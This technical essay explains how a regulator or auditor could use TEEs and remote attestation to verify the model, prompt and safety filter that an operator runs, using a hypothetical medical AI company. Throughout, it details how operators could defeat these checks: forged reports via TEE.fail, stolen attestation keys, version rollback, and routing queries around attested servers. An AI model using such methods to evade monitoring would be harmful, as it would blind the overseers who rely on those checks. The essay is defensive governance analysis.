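Much the same method works for secret model weights. Weights don't need compiling, so there is no build step, and the audit tool runs benchmarks on them instead of analysing code. In Imamura's version, an open-source server program hashes the weights it loads and includes the hash in its signed report. The auditor can trust that hash after checking the server program.

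Schnabl and colleagues had already built a system for running the benchmark. The developer and the auditor each send encrypted files to a TEE, so the auditor never sees the weights and the developer never sees the test questions. The TEE runs the test and signs the score together with hashes of the model, the test code and the data.

The researchers used Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which had to run the model on ordinary processors. The system produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, while a GPU without a TEE produced 202 a second at $0.12. The enclave therefore cost about 48 times as much per token. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is for ordinary processors without the TEE. The extra cost may not matter much for a test that an auditor runs once per version, because 100,000 tokens would cost only $5.80 and take about 15 hours. Memory is a more serious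 limit, and it forced the researchers to use the 4-bit version of a small model. They expect GPUs with their own TEEs to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

To get around the memory limit, the system can also quantise a model inside the TEE and sign the hashes of both versions. A developer could then deploy the full model and cite the audit of the quantised one. The medical regulator shouldn't accept this without further tests, because the two versions' MMLU scores were far apart.

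*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a GPU with a TEE, Nvidia's H100, together with an Intel processor. Its signed evidence covers the GPU's driver and firmware and the model, as well as training, fine-tuning, quantisation and chat sessions. An auditor could use it to trace the medical model from an approved base model and dataset, through fine-tuning, to the final weights and their test scores.

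Large datasets posed a particular problem, because they don't fit in the TEE's protected memory. The system has to read them from an ordinary disk, where the operator could alter a record after the system had hashed the file. It therefore hashes each record as it reads it. Training software usually reads records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would come out differently each time, so the researchers multiply the hashes together:

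dataset hash = ∏ h(*dᵢ*, *i*)^*cᵢ*

Here *dᵢ* is the record at position *i*, *cᵢ* is the number of times the system read it, and *h* turns each record and its position into a number in a finite field. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the product. Including the position prevents the operator from secretly supplying one record when the software requests another.

Most of the costs were modest. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, apart from the last row, which involves no model:

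| Task | Without attestation | With attestation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, with data read from disk | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
| Quantisation | 774 seconds | 813 seconds | 5% |
| MMLU test, with data read from disk | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| Chat session of 50 prompts | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Single-prompt test | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |
| Preparing part of a book dataset, read from disk | 236 seconds | 379 seconds | 60% |

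Chantasantitam and colleagues give lower percentages because they divide the extra time by the total time with attestation. The single-prompt test shows a large overhead because hashing the model and the other inputs and outputs took 27 seconds. A chat session needs about the same hashing time, spread over all its prompts. The times without attestation were also measured inside the TEE, so the table leaves out any time the TEE adds.

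The largest model tested was 15 GB and ran on one GPU, whereas each of the medical company's servers has eight accelerators. The auditor also needs a trusted authority to say which datasets and models are acceptable, because signed evidence that the company fine-tuned its model on a certain dataset is of little use if nobody has examined the dataset.

### New versions and withdrawn ones

Sadeghi and Stüble noted that every patch changes the configuration, even if the machine keeps the properties people care about. If each patch needed full approval, the medical company would have to choose between running software with known security holes and unapproved software.

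When the weights, system prompt or filter change, it would make sense for the regulator to test the changed system and then sign new reference values. For a driver patch, the chip vendor could publish the hash and the auditor could sign it after a shorter set of tests. Skipping the tests would be risky, because low-level code can change a model's answers, as a compiler fault did at Anthropic. The company should not sign its own reference values. Two people should have to sign each new value, so that one corrupt insider, like Ronald Harris in Nevada, couldn't approve a rigged version.

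The signed values form a list of allowed versions, and the regulator retires a version by removing it. Imamura describes policies that allow or deny particular hashes. The auditor needs an allow list because a deny list can exclude a library with a known flaw, but on its own would accept any program that nobody had seen before, including a secretly altered model. Hugenroth and colleagues recommend a public log that nobody can rewrite unnoticed, partly because it helps distribute notices of withdrawal.

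Suppose list 7 allows version 2.0 of the medical system, which turns out to give dangerous doses for small children. The regulator issues list 8, which drops version 2.0 and adds a repaired version 2.1. The company might want to go back to version 2.0, perhaps because version 2.1 refuses more questions and patients are leaving. Version 2.0 still has a genuine signature on list 7, so checking the signature alone wouldn't expose the rollback, but an auditor with list 8 would reject version 2.0.

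Hospital software that checks the company's servers automatically would be easier to fool, because the company could send it list 7 and withhold list 8. To prevent this, the software should store the highest list number it has received and reject any lower one. Each list should also expire, say after seven days, which would require the regulator to keep issuing new ones. A newly installed copy, which has no stored number, could then accept version 2.0 for at most a week after that version was withdrawn.

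The numbers should apply to the lists rather than the software, because it is sometimes right to return to an older version. If version 2.1 proved even worse and version 1.9 never had the dosing fault, the regulator could put version 1.9 on list 9.

The company also needs time to update 64 servers. The regulator could allow both the old and new versions for 48 hours during a routine change. If the update fixes a dosing fault, it might allow no overlap, and each server would have to stay offline until it was updated.

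A security hole in the chips would create extra work even if the medical software was fine. The vendor would revoke the affected firmware, and Imamura notes that certificates issued under it would then fail verification. The filter's supplier would have to repeat its build and audit on repaired machines. If the build wasn't reproducible, the new program could have a different measurement even if the source code hadn't changed, and the company would have to reinstall the filter on all 64 servers. With a reproducible build, the measurement would stay the same and only the certificates would need replacing.

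## Asking the machine to report what it runs

The regulator has a signed list of reference values for the medical system, and the auditor must now find out what each of the company's 64 servers has loaded. The files on a server's drive can't prove what it has loaded, so the auditor uses remote attestation, in which the running server provides a report signed by its chips.

### One check, from challenge to verdict

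Birkholz and colleagues would call the server the attester, the auditor the verifier, the regulator the relying party and the chip vendors the endorsers. A hospital that wants proof before sending patients' records could also be a relying party. Somebody must also supply the reference values (the regulator for the medical software, the vendors for their own firmware) and set the rules for judging the evidence. The architecture allows one organisation to hold several roles, so the company could run its own verifier, but an auditor shouldn't accept that verifier's verdict.

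A check of server 12 would go as follows:

1. The server starts, and each layer of software hashes the next before running it, up to the medical application.
2. The auditor sends a nonce.
3. The processor signs a report containing the nonce, the recorded hashes, its firmware version and whether debugging is off.
4. The auditor follows the certificate chain from the attestation key to the vendor's root key, and checks that the vendor hasn't revoked any certificate on the way.
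5. The auditor confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the hashes with the regulator's current list.
6. The auditor signs a result and sends it to the regulator, which decides what to do. It might tolerate week-old firmware but never an altered safety filter.

The processor has only a few registers for hashes, so each register combines many of them. When the server loads a component *c*, the register's value changes from *r* to

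*r*′ = H(*r*, H(*c*)).

The final value depends on every component and their order. A malicious kernel (the core of the operating system) could add entries, but it couldn't remove the entry the previous layer made for it, so it couldn't restore the approved value.

This works only for the files that the server measures. If the company raised the filter's blocking threshold in a measured settings file, the register would change. But a basic set-up may measure only the firmware, the kernel and the start-up options, which leaves out everything on the disk, including the medical application.

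Step 4 still lets the company answer with a genuine chip from somewhere else. To prevent this, the verifier can store the keys of particular devices and accept no others, as Birkholz and colleagues describe. The auditor could record the keys of the 512 accelerators and their servers' processors during a visit. That wouldn't reveal a 65th server, but it would stop the company from using one to answer for server 12.

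A result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the background-check model, a hospital receives the server's raw report and forwards it to the verifier. In the passport model, the server gets a signed result from the verifier and shows it to every hospital that asks. The passport model takes less work when thousands of hospitals connect, but the result is older by the time a hospital receives it, so it should expire quickly.

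### From the processor to the accelerators

The medical application would run in a confidential virtual machine, a complete simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with a key the server's administrator never has. Intel's version is TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. This protection covers data only while it is in the processor's memory, but the accelerators do nearly all of the model's arithmetic.

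NVIDIA added its own version of confidential computing to its GPUs with the H100. Much of the design is secret, so *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs it from public documents and intercepted messages between components. The virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret and derive 44 keys from it, which protect the data passing between them. A firewall also hides most of the GPU from the host. When the researchers read the GPU's control registers from outside, 7.94% of reads returned a non-zero value in ordinary mode and 0.02% did in confidential mode. Some control information still travelled unencrypted between the CPU and the GPU, and the researchers reported this to NVIDIA.

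The GPU signs its own report, and a verifier program inside the virtual machine can check it. The verifier first collects five certificates. The GPU supplies two of them, an attestation certificate that holds the public key for checking the report and a device identity certificate that identifies the individual GPU by a key NVIDIA burned into it at the factory. The driver (the software that controls the GPU) supplies the other three, which are the provisioner, model and root certificates. A compromised driver could supply a false root certificate, so the verifier substitutes its own copy of NVIDIA's. It then verifies each signature and checks with an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has been revoked.

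Next, the verifier requests the report, which holds 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and settings. It downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of permitted values for that version of the driver and firmware, and checks each record against them. A single mismatch means the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready".

None of the 64 records identifies the model, so a GPU running a different model could produce the same report. NVIDIA has reference values for its own firmware but none for a medical model. Evidence about the model has to come from the virtual machine that loads it.

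The auditor therefore needs both reports, and needs to know that they belong together. Otherwise the company could pair server 12's processor report with a report from a spare GPU in the next room, while server 12 sent its work to an unprotected one. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, address this with a shared nonce. The GPU's nonce must be a fixed function of the values behind the processor's nonce, such as the auditor's challenge *n* and the server's public encryption key *K*:

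*n*(GPU) = *f*(*n*, *K*).

The auditor can recompute this value and reject a GPU report that answered any other challenge. But a shared nonce doesn't prove that the two chips are in the same box, because software could forward the challenge to a GPU elsewhere. The auditor also relies on the measured software in the virtual machine to check its connected GPU and send the model's work only to that GPU. In its documentation, Intel recommends a combined check over a GPU-only one because the processor's protected environment establishes trust in the GPU and manages the data flowing to it.

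Each of the company's servers has eight GPUs. Under the MITRE draft, every GPU needs its own report, so a full round would involve 64 processor reports and 512 GPU reports. If one report fails, the whole server fails. There is no settled format for combining these reports, but in July 2026 engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA proposed one for Microsoft's cloud (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*).

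The auditor should also check who signed each report. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation*, a virtual security chip, which is software that Google manages, signs some reports in its cloud, and a hardware security processor signs others. A customer who trusts Google might accept either. If Google were the operator under audit, a signature from its own software would add little assurance beyond Google's own word, unless the hardware had measured that software first. Spina and colleagues want every report to disclose whether a cloud provider or a vendor's online service stands between the chip and the person checking.

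### Measuring at launch and while running

*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) says that if the signature, measurement and nonce are all correct, there is evidence that the machine "was launched with the approved software state". This evidence covers only the launch, so if server 12 started in March, a report that it signs in June may miss code that an intruder loaded in April.

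An administrator may be able to change a running machine without breaking into it. Many data centres manage their software with Kubernetes, and *EnclaveX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and work there with full privileges. In the paper's design, a component of the measured kernel hashes the application as it runs, and a separate service gives the application decryption keys only if the hash is correct. The kernel also blocks memory dumps, so an administrator who logs in shouldn't be able to get the keys.

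The MITRE draft goes further and has the server collect evidence about its running software every 60 seconds by default. Monitoring software inside the virtual machine hashes important tables in the kernel and compares the loaded kernel modules with a permitted list. It also records which programs start and which outside addresses they contact. If the company's router ran inside the virtual machine and sent patients' questions to another firm's model, the monitor would record connections to an unlisted address. It would not detect those connections if the router ran on a separate, unmeasured machine.

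Checks made while the system runs also have gaps. Spina and colleagues concede that an intruder with enough privilege can redirect kernel functions without altering the tables, and that hashing may miss Python code that a program fetches as it runs. The monitor also raises no alarm when intruders keep to the normal pattern of activity or when someone changes a value in the application's memory. If somebody raised the filter's threshold in memory instead of in the file, the launch hashes would still match and the monitor would probably not raise an alarm. There is also no standard way yet to monitor what a GPU is doing.

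The two kinds of measurement depend on each other. The monitor is software on the company's server, and the auditor can rely on it only because the launch measurement shows that the server loaded the right monitor.

### Unlocking the weights

With attestation alone, the company could run unapproved software until somebody checked. Key release makes a passed check a condition of getting the model at all. It works like this:

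1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the key to a key-release service.
2. The operator copies the encrypted file to its server, where it is useless without the key.
3. The virtual machine sends the service its attestation report.
4. If the report passes, the service sends the key in a form that only this virtual machine can read.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and sends them to the GPU over their encrypted link.

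Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) also considers a version in which only the accelerator can obtain the key. The processor then passes on encrypted data that it cannot read, so the operator's software on the processor does not need its own protected environment.

Key release also helps check the weights. Model files can exceed 100 GB, and Spina and colleagues consider it too slow to hash them at start-up the way ordinary programs are hashed. They rely instead on authenticated encryption, in which decryption fails if anyone has altered the file. The server has to decrypt the weights anyway, so it checks their integrity at the same time, and it should record the resulting digest as evidence.

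This is a strong control for a developer with secret weights. An operator couldn't run the model without its safeguards on a 65th server, because the software there would fail the check and never receive the key. The operator could still run a different model on that server.

The medical model's weights are public, however, so the company can download an unencrypted copy and run it anywhere. The regulator would have to restrict access to something else that the medical service needs, such as the key used to sign answers, if hospitals' software accepts only signed ones. Whoever runs the key service must also be independent of the company, or the company could approve its own servers. The key service could also withhold keys after a failed check, which is one way to stop a system.

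Pattern Labs and Anthropic make the arrangement conditional on the service provider guaranteeing that nobody has leaked the hardware's secret key. That is reasonable for a developer renting machines from a cloud company it trusts, but in an audit, the company giving the guarantee may be the one under suspicion.

### A deployment that customers can check

The AI company Cohere sells a service, Model Vault Encrypted, which runs its models in confidential virtual machines with NVIDIA GPUs. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how customers can check the service before they send any data. The customer acts as the auditor, using a proxy program on its own computers.

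When a virtual machine starts, it generates an encryption key pair. The secret key stays inside, and the signed report includes the public one. According to Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment*, the proxy then makes five checks in every session:

1. It fetches the public key together with the attestation evidence.
2. It confirms that the evidence is authentic. On AMD machines it checks the processor's report itself, against AMD's certificates. On Intel machines it checks a signed token from Intel's verification service. NVIDIA's service checks the GPU in both cases.
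3. It confirms that the hardware and software match an approved policy.
4. It confirms that the public key belongs to the attested virtual machine.
5. It confirms that the evidence is fresh. The AMD report must contain the proxy's own nonce, and the Intel token is valid for only a few minutes.

The proxy connects only if every check passes. It then encrypts the customer's question with the public key, so only an attested virtual machine can read it.

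This last step connects the server's report to the answers that users receive. The medical company's router would handle only encrypted text, so it could no longer read a patient's question and send it to a cheaper model. Ordinary web encryption often doesn't provide this protection, because large services commonly decrypt traffic at a load balancer, which spreads requests over many servers, instead of at the attested machine. Spina and colleagues say that this affects most real deployments. They recommend either load balancers that pass encrypted traffic straight through or a second layer of encryption inside the first. Cohere uses the second method.

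Cohere's measurements also cover the disk. On AMD machines, the server measures the start-up command, which includes a hash that fixes the contents of the entire read-only file system. Another measured file restricts which containers (packaged programs) and processes may run, which should limit what an administrator can do after launch.

Customers also see a green shield in Cohere's app when a model passes. Cohere warns them not to treat it as proof, because nothing ties the display to the customer's own connection. An auditor should be as wary of any dashboard an operator provides. Every response from Cohere does come with an attestation certificate that the customer's software can check. Sokolov proposes something similar for AI agents, with each record of an action pointing to a recent attestation result.

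Cohere publishes its policies in signed releases and describes the measured code as open source and reproducible, so outsiders can work out the expected hashes. Cohere still decides which software is approved. This arrangement suits a customer who wants to know that the advertised software is running, but in the medical case the regulator would have to sign the policy.

### Who has to trust whom

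NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party to such a deployment is trusted to do and what it should never be able to reach:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Defining the approved workload and protecting its model | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs |
| Customer that owns the data | Deciding what data enters the service and what it may log | Readable weights, model keys and the model's internals |
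| Platform operator | Keeping the machines available and launching the system correctly | Readable weights, model keys and the contents of protected memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Correct protection, measurements, patches and enforcement of key release | Working model keys, unless it runs the key service |
| Application developer | The application's behavior, access rules and logging | The model provider's keys and readable weights |
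| Key-release authority | Applying the release rules and recording what it does | Control of the host or virtual machine, by default |
| End user | Sending permitted inputs | The model's internals and administrative control |

The table divides powers among separate parties, but the medical company would hold several of them. It operates the platform, develops the application and probably decides what patient data to keep. If it also supplied the virtual machine's contents and ran the key service, hardly anyone else could check it. An audit would need the regulator, or its appointee, to approve the workload and control the reference values.

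NVIDIA also lists threats the arrangement doesn't protect against, including a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider, an application that logs private data, a corrupt administrator of the key service, and physical attack. The last exclusion is serious when the party under audit owns the building.

### What the MITRE draft asks of AI systems

Spina and colleagues wrote their framework with two companies, Fr0ntierX and Invary, and MITRE's draft for public review is dated May 2026. It has seven controls specifically for AI. Four concern what the server loads:

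- The weights pass an integrity check during decryption.
- The model publisher's signature covers the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into the units that the model processes.
- A signed list names the outside data sources that the model may consult.
- The server hashes the system prompts, filter rules and safety policies, preferably in separate files so that each has its own hash.

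The other three apply while the model runs. Monitoring software checks that the programs serving the model behave as expected and consult only the listed data sources. The server can also accept warnings from outside tools that look for gradual changes in the model's answers, but the draft doesn't yet define a format for those warnings.

A server immediately loses trust if it fails a measurement of its hardware, loaded software or kernel. Unusual application behavior may only trigger an alert, so that operators can adjust their rules before enforcing them. A server also fails if it stops reporting for twice the normal interval, which is two minutes by default. Otherwise, a company under audit could avoid a bad result by stopping the reports.

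Reporting could place considerable demands on a large operator. If all 512 GPUs produced a report every minute, the auditor would have to handle about 737,000 reports a day. To limit the traffic, the draft lets a verifier inside or next to the protected environment examine the raw evidence and send out only signed verdicts. The auditor would have to attest the verifier as well, including the rules it applies.

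The framework's GPU requirements are guidance and not yet binding on adopters, and an open-source reference implementation is still future work. The framework also assumes that the application's operator is mainly worried about a dishonest host or insider, and it lets the operator supply the expected hashes for its own application and the rules for normal behavior. A regulator could use much of the design, but it would have to stop the medical company from supplying those hashes and rules, because the company could otherwise set the standards its own application is checked against.

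### What it costs in speed

Encrypting the traffic to and between GPUs takes time. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the cost on one server with Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200 GPUs. They ran each workload with protection on and off, using the same disks and GPUs. Their main results were:

| Workload | Loss of speed with protection on |
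|---|---|
| Serving a 229-billion-parameter model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Serving the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Serving on one GPU with patched, well-configured software | Under 1% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Serving with unsuitable software settings, or with long prompts and short answers | 30–40% |

The serving figures in the first three rows are for software that the researchers had tuned. Protection doesn't slow the GPU's calculations, but it adds about 12 microseconds to each instruction from the processor. In a synthetic test with 181 instructions for each step of text generation, protection made a step take 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the instructions one by one, but only 4% longer when it bundled them in advance. Traffic between GPUs adds a delay that bundling can't remove, which is why training slows down more.

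Schambach and colleagues found a much larger loss on an older H200 GPU running Llama-3.1-8B. Throughput fell by 63% at the smallest batch size and by 35% with 64 requests at a time. Nearly all of this loss came from the basic protection rather than their additional checks. The two studies used different hardware and software, so their results don't directly conflict. Asad and Grunseid also measured a 35–39% loss on one GPU before they changed the settings, which suggests that tuning explains much of the difference.

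For the medical company, a 3% loss is equivalent to losing about 15 of its 512 accelerators, and a 35% loss is equivalent to losing about 179. A regulator that hears complaints about the loss should therefore ask how the company configured its software. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, but they note that NVIDIA reports similarly low figures. They didn't measure how long attestation or starting the virtual machine takes, and they assumed that the protection is secure.

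### What a pass means for server 12

Suppose that server 12 passes. The processor's report and all eight GPU reports are valid, answer the same challenge, include the server's encryption key and match the regulator's current list. If the hardware is sound and its attestation keys are still secret, the auditor can conclude that:

- the chips that the auditor registered for server 12 signed the reports after the auditor sent its nonce;
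- the virtual machine started with the approved firmware, kernel and medical application;
- the GPUs were in confidential mode, with debugging off and firmware that NVIDIA permits;
- the application loaded the approved weights, system prompt and filter, provided that the measurements cover them;
- a question encrypted with the key in the report can be read only inside the attested virtual machine.

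The pass does not prove that:

- the software has stayed the same since the server measured it;
- server 12 produced the answers that patients received over an ordinary web connection;
- the approved software gives safe advice, or treats patients and testers alike;
- server 12 is in the building where the company says it is;
- the other 63 servers run the approved software, or that there is no 65th;
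- the attestation keys are still secret.

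## When the operator can tamper with the machine that reports

The clean result for server 12 is reliable only if nobody has altered the server's chips and its attestation keys have never left them. The auditor can't check either condition over a network. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, so a company that copied the key could sign a passing report on a laptop and run whatever it liked on server 12.

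*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), disclosed in October 2025, showed that someone with physical access to a server and under $1,000 of equipment could get false reports accepted for Intel and NVIDIA systems and read secret keys from memory protected by an AMD processor. Earlier work had put the cost of comparable equipment at around $170,000.

The AMD finding is narrower, because the team didn't forge AMD's own reports. Researchers at ETH Zurich did that in April 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that their attack needed only software. A forged Intel report passed at Intel's highest trust level, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual. An auditor who insisted on fully updated machines would therefore have accepted it.

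The Hacker News (2025) reported that there was no evidence anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. This is only mildly reassuring, because a forged report looks the same as a genuine one.

### Why the vendors exclude physical attacks

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) says the research does not change the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position, and AMD plans no fix. Intel has indicated that an update can't repair the weakness in existing processors.

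The vendors accepted this weakness so that they could protect more memory with less loss of speed. Intel's earlier design for personal computers protected memory more strongly, but it covered only 512 MB, whereas the server version covers up to 1 TB. A large model wouldn't fit in 512 MB, so an AI operator has to use the weaker kind. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a general trend towards protection that has little effect on speed, even when it is less resistant to physical attack.

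Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a trusted execution environment (TEE) separates the company that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the customer who controls the data. This arrangement makes sense for most cloud customers. A hospital that rents a server from Google worries about hackers and dishonest administrators. It doesn't much worry about a stranger opening the server, because Google's data centres have armed guards and biometric locks. Google could open the server itself, but it would lose far more business than it could gain.

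The medical company's auditor can't rely on the building's security, because the company owns the building. Its guards would stop burglars but not the company's own engineers, who are the people the auditor is worried about. In a fuller statement, Intel advises anyone relying on these reports to understand how well the machines are physically protected. An auditor who followed this advice would have to conclude that the 64 servers have no physical protection against their owner.

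Vendors do fix flaws that can be exploited with software alone, but the fixes can take months to arrive. The Hacker News (2026) describes two such flaws in AMD's server processors. Exploiting either one requires control of the hypervisor (the program that runs a server's virtual machines), which the operator has. AMD dated its first fixes 12 August and planned to send further firmware to server makers in November and December. The operator also decides when to install updates, so the auditor should set a minimum firmware version and reject reports from anything older. In September another attack, DDRop, broke both Intel's and AMD's protection.

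### Where the reasoning can fail

A stolen key is only one of the ways in which an auditor could accept a report and still be wrong about what the company runs. The failures differ in what they would look like from outside:

| Link that breaks | What the medical company might do | What the auditor would see |
|---|---|---|
| The key | Sign reports with a key copied from server 12 | The right measurement, a fresh nonce and valid certificates |
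| The identity of the machine | Answer server 12's challenge with a genuine report from another machine | An unfamiliar chip number, if the auditor has a register of chips. Otherwise nothing unusual |
| The reference value | Get an altered program's hash onto the approved list | A perfect match |
| The verifier | Run the checking program itself, or corrupt whoever runs it | A signed pass. The original report would fail if someone else checked it |
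| The path between the report and real use | Keep server 12 clean and send patients' questions elsewhere | A truthful report, but answers or network traffic that don't fit it |

The auditor can detect most substitutions using a register of chips compiled during a visit. The register can't expose a stolen key, because a key copied from server 12 comes with server 12's certificate. The auditor might catch a forger by switching the server off during an inspection and checking whether its reports continue, but a careful forger would stop sending them.

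In tests, Chuang and colleagues substituted an NVIDIA report from a different computer for their own and passed the check while running the work with no TEE protection.

Imamura treats the supplier of reference values as a possible adversary who may present values that are forged, outdated or for different code. Even an honest supplier may leave outsiders with little to check. According to the Ritual engineer's post, Google signs the measurements of its cloud firmware but doesn't publish the source code, so a customer can confirm that a server started the file Google intended but can't rebuild that file from source.

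Verifiers need similar scrutiny. Sokolov lists the verifier's independence among the things an auditor has to trust, along with the vendor's certificates and supply chain. Microsoft runs a service that checks reports for its cloud customers. The Ritual engineer calls it a proprietary black box because customers receive Microsoft's signature on a verdict but can't reproduce the reasoning. An auditor should run its own verifier and keep the original reports so that a second verifier can check them later.

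Improving the report would not expose the last failure in the table, because the report is already true. The auditor has to examine the answers or look for other machines instead.

### Proving which building a server is in

Several replies to TEE.fail are attempts to establish custody, meaning who controls a machine and whether it is safe from tampering. Ordinary attestation provides no evidence of either. At the time of the Ritual engineer's post, Google did not sign any statement that a standard virtual machine protected by Intel or AMD chips was in one of its buildings. Someone could start Google's published firmware in a basement and get a report that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

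Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, designed a way to tie a report to a known data centre. It uses a second security chip, the TPM, which also records what a server loads as it starts. For a customer who rents a whole server, the check works roughly like this:

1. The cloud provider signs a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
2. The auditor sends a nonce and receives one report from the processor and another based on the TPM.
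3. The auditor checks the processor vendor's certificates for the first and the cloud provider's for the second.
4. The auditor confirms that both reports contain the nonce and agree about what the virtual machine loaded.
5. The auditor confirms that the processor's report includes a hash of the public key that verifies the TPM evidence.

The last two steps prevent what the researchers call a mix-and-match attack. Without them, the medical company could run its service in its own building and rent one untampered cloud server to supply the TPM evidence.

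The researchers tested the design on Intel servers in Google's cloud. It suits AMD's processors less well, because they lack comparable registers for recording what a virtual machine loads after launch. Customers who rent only a virtual machine get weaker evidence, because the provider both runs and certifies the software TPM. If that link fails, the customer still has ordinary attestation.

The design assumes that the data centre's owner is a disinterested third party. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud provider would damage its reputation and future revenue by attacking its own machines. That is plausible if the medical company rents its servers from a large provider. If the company owns the data centre, it would sign the certificates for its own TPMs, and the auditor could at best get proof that the servers are in the company's building. The method also fails when a cloud provider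 is audited for a model it serves from its own machines.

A government operator is even harder to audit, because it may have legal power over the provider. The Ritual engineer's post gives the example of national security letters. The US government uses these to demand records, usually under a gag order, and issued more than 11,000 in 2023. Choosing a provider in another country would help if the state under audit couldn't put pressure on it there.

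### Having an organisation vouch for its chips

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a simpler method that doesn't need a TPM. An organisation reads each processor's unique number from evidence signed by the chip vendor, then signs its own certificate for that number. The auditor performs the usual attestation and checks that the number in the report matches one in the organisation's certificates. The extra check takes about 5 milliseconds, compared with roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds to get a report from a TPM. The method works with Intel, AMD and Arm designs, although Sakurai could test the Arm version only in an emulator.

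Requiring a certificate from the organisation as well as the vendor stops an outsider from using a key stolen from some other machine. The vendor's certificate ties the stolen key to the chip it came from, which the organisation never certified. The organisation can also withdraw its certificate as soon as it sells a server or discovers tampering, without waiting for the vendor.

Sakurai does not cover attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, and the medical company can reach its own. If the company signed the certificates for its 64 servers, the auditor would still be relying on the company's word. The regulator could inspect the servers and sign the certificates instead, and the auditor would then know that each report carried the number of an inspected chip. But the company's engineers could copy server 12's key the next day and use it to forge reports that carried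 the approved number.

The vendors have similar schemes. AMD lets registered cloud companies use a signing key that identifies them as the source of a report. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements are meant for any owner but cover only Intel machines. All of these are useful when the auditor trusts the owner and fears an impostor.

In the Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project from Rezabek and colleagues' paper, independent organisations keep a joint register of chips and their locations. A majority must approve each addition, so the register doesn't depend on a single owner's signature. According to the Ritual engineer's post, only the first of three planned levels was running, in which people verify in person who has the hardware. This is closer to what an audit needs, because the people checking don't work for the operator. But in the medical case, they would correctly record that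 the company has the machines, and they wouldn't be there when its engineers opened one.

### Putting the machines in neutral hands

The auditor could instead require the company to give up physical control by renting servers from a host that both the company and the regulator accept. The company would still choose the software and manage its service over the network, but it couldn't open the machines, so the methods of Sakurai and of Rezabek and colleagues would become useful again.

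Neutral hosting doesn't remove the risk of a corrupt employee. The Ritual engineer estimates that TEE.fail takes about 15 minutes, so brief access would be enough. But someone would have to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a working server and retrieve the data, and several people would probably know about it. A company that wants to save money on computing is unlikely to attempt this.

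The regulator could spread the service over several hosts in different countries. If they all ran the same calculations, one honest host could expose a false result by producing a different one. But each additional host is another place from which patients' data could leak, so I expect a medical service would use two or three hosts at most.

The main drawback is cost, as the company may already own 512 accelerators. A smaller arrangement would leave the service where it is and use neutral machines only for checking. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal of this kind by the researcher Yonadav Shavit for verifying how a developer trained a model. The two sides would run the verification on a cluster that both trust. This protects the checking equipment from the operator, but the servers that answer patients remain in the company's building.

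Two hostile states may struggle to agree on any host, because each would have to believe that the other couldn't bribe, hack or legally compel it.

### Revoking a stolen key

If the auditor learns that someone has stolen server 12's key, the vendor can revoke the key's certificate and the auditor will reject the server's reports. But the theft is hard to detect, because the forged reports contain no sign of it. Revoking the keys of every vulnerable processor isn't realistic because, according to Chuang and colleagues, their results affect nearly all the server TEEs then on sale.

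The key may also have been stolen before the company bought the server. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform*, a post on Intel's public forum, Elod pointed out that a thief could take a key from a second-hand processor and use it months or years later. Elod asked whether replacing the keys, inspecting the machine and then locking it up would solve this, but received no replies.

Intel's ownership scheme could solve part of this problem. A factory reset gives the machine a new identity, so reports forged under the old one fail verification against the owner's current endorsements. An inspector could supervise the reset, record the new identity and seal the server before leaving. The order matters because any key the company copied between the reset and the sealing would remain valid. Sakurai's scheme doesn't yet have resettable identifiers, which are left for future work.

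Resetting the machine without sealing it would achieve little in the company's own building, because the company's engineers could repeat the theft as soon as the inspector left.

### Tamper evidence instead of perfect protection

Ansari argues that regulators should adopt tamper evidence as the standard rather than wait for chips that nobody can break into. Nuclear inspections use the same standard, under which an operator may be able to interfere with the equipment but has to expect that inspectors will find out.

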